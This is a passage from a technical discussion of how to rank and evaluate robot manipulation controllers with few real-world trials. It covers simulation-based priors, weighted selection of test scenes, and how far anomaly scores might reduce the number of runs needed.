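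Unlike AnyRank's guarantee, these estimates depend on the prior and the assumed similarity. If two seeds look alike but one has a rare fault, results from the good one will make the faulty one look better than it is.

The method measures how similar two controllers are by comparing the actions they choose in the same recorded situations. Real observations without outcomes can therefore be useful even if they don't predict success. In the grasping study, for example, the team could compare all 60 controllers' actions on its 100 photographs and use the similarities to decide which controllers to run.

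### What an uncertainty signal could add

SureSim, AnyRank and RAVEL use simulated or previously measured performance rather than anomaly scores or other label-free uncertainty signals, though such signals could still help in several ways.

One way to use the merged scores is as a prior. A team could calculate AnyRank's predicted gaps from them instead of from simulated success rates, and the error guarantee would still hold. The towel experiment suggests that this would save few runs for a complete ranking. The saving could be much larger if the team used the merged ranking to choose five finalists from 60 controllers. At 62 runs each, testing the finalists takes 310 runs instead of 3,720, or about 6 to 8 hours instead of 76 to 95. However, the finalists may not include the best controller, and no number of runs with them would reveal this.

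An uncertainty signal could also help to choose the scenes for real trials. The SureSim researchers suggest concentrating trials where simulation and reality are likely to disagree, but leave this for future work. Selecting difficult scenes would normally bias the estimate. To prevent this, the team can give each scene i a known probability p_i of a real trial and divide its measured error by that probability:

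Δ_i = f_i + (Y_i − f_i)/p_i if the scene gets a real trial, and Δ_i = f_i otherwise.

The average of Δ_i is an unbiased estimate of real performance. SureSim is the special case in which every scene has the same probability.

Suppose an anomaly score marks 100 of 1,000 scenes as unfamiliar. Simulation and reality disagree in half of those scenes and in 5 percent of the others, equally often in each direction. With 60 real trials, the best plan is to test each unfamiliar scene with a probability of about 16 percent and each familiar one with a probability of 5 percent. This is as precise as about 77 trials spread evenly. If the disagreements actually come from friction and are equally common in both groups, the anomaly score is misleading. The same plan still gives an unbiased estimate, but it is only as precise as 53 evenly spread trials, a loss of seven.

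Whether anomaly scores can identify the scenes where simulation and reality disagree is uncertain.

The signal could also be a covariate, used with the simulated score to predict the real outcome in each scene, but it would have to vary between scenes. An average over all the photographs, like the one in VSDR, gives a controller the same value in every scene, so it can't explain why the controller succeeds in one scene and fails in another.

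With unlimited simulation and the best weights, a predictor whose correlation with real outcomes is R gives an estimate with variance (1 − R²)σ²(Y)/n. Raising R from 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore reduce the number of real runs needed by about 20 percent. However, tests by Keller and colleagues suggest a smaller gain is likely. Within a single task, their best uncertainty scores were higher for a failing start than for a successful one about 60 percent of the time. If the scores are normally distributed and failures are as common as successes, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. Used alone, such a score would save about 3 percent of the real runs, or two of the 62 needed to tell an 80 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. It could save even less when combined with a simulated score that already predicts some of the same failures.
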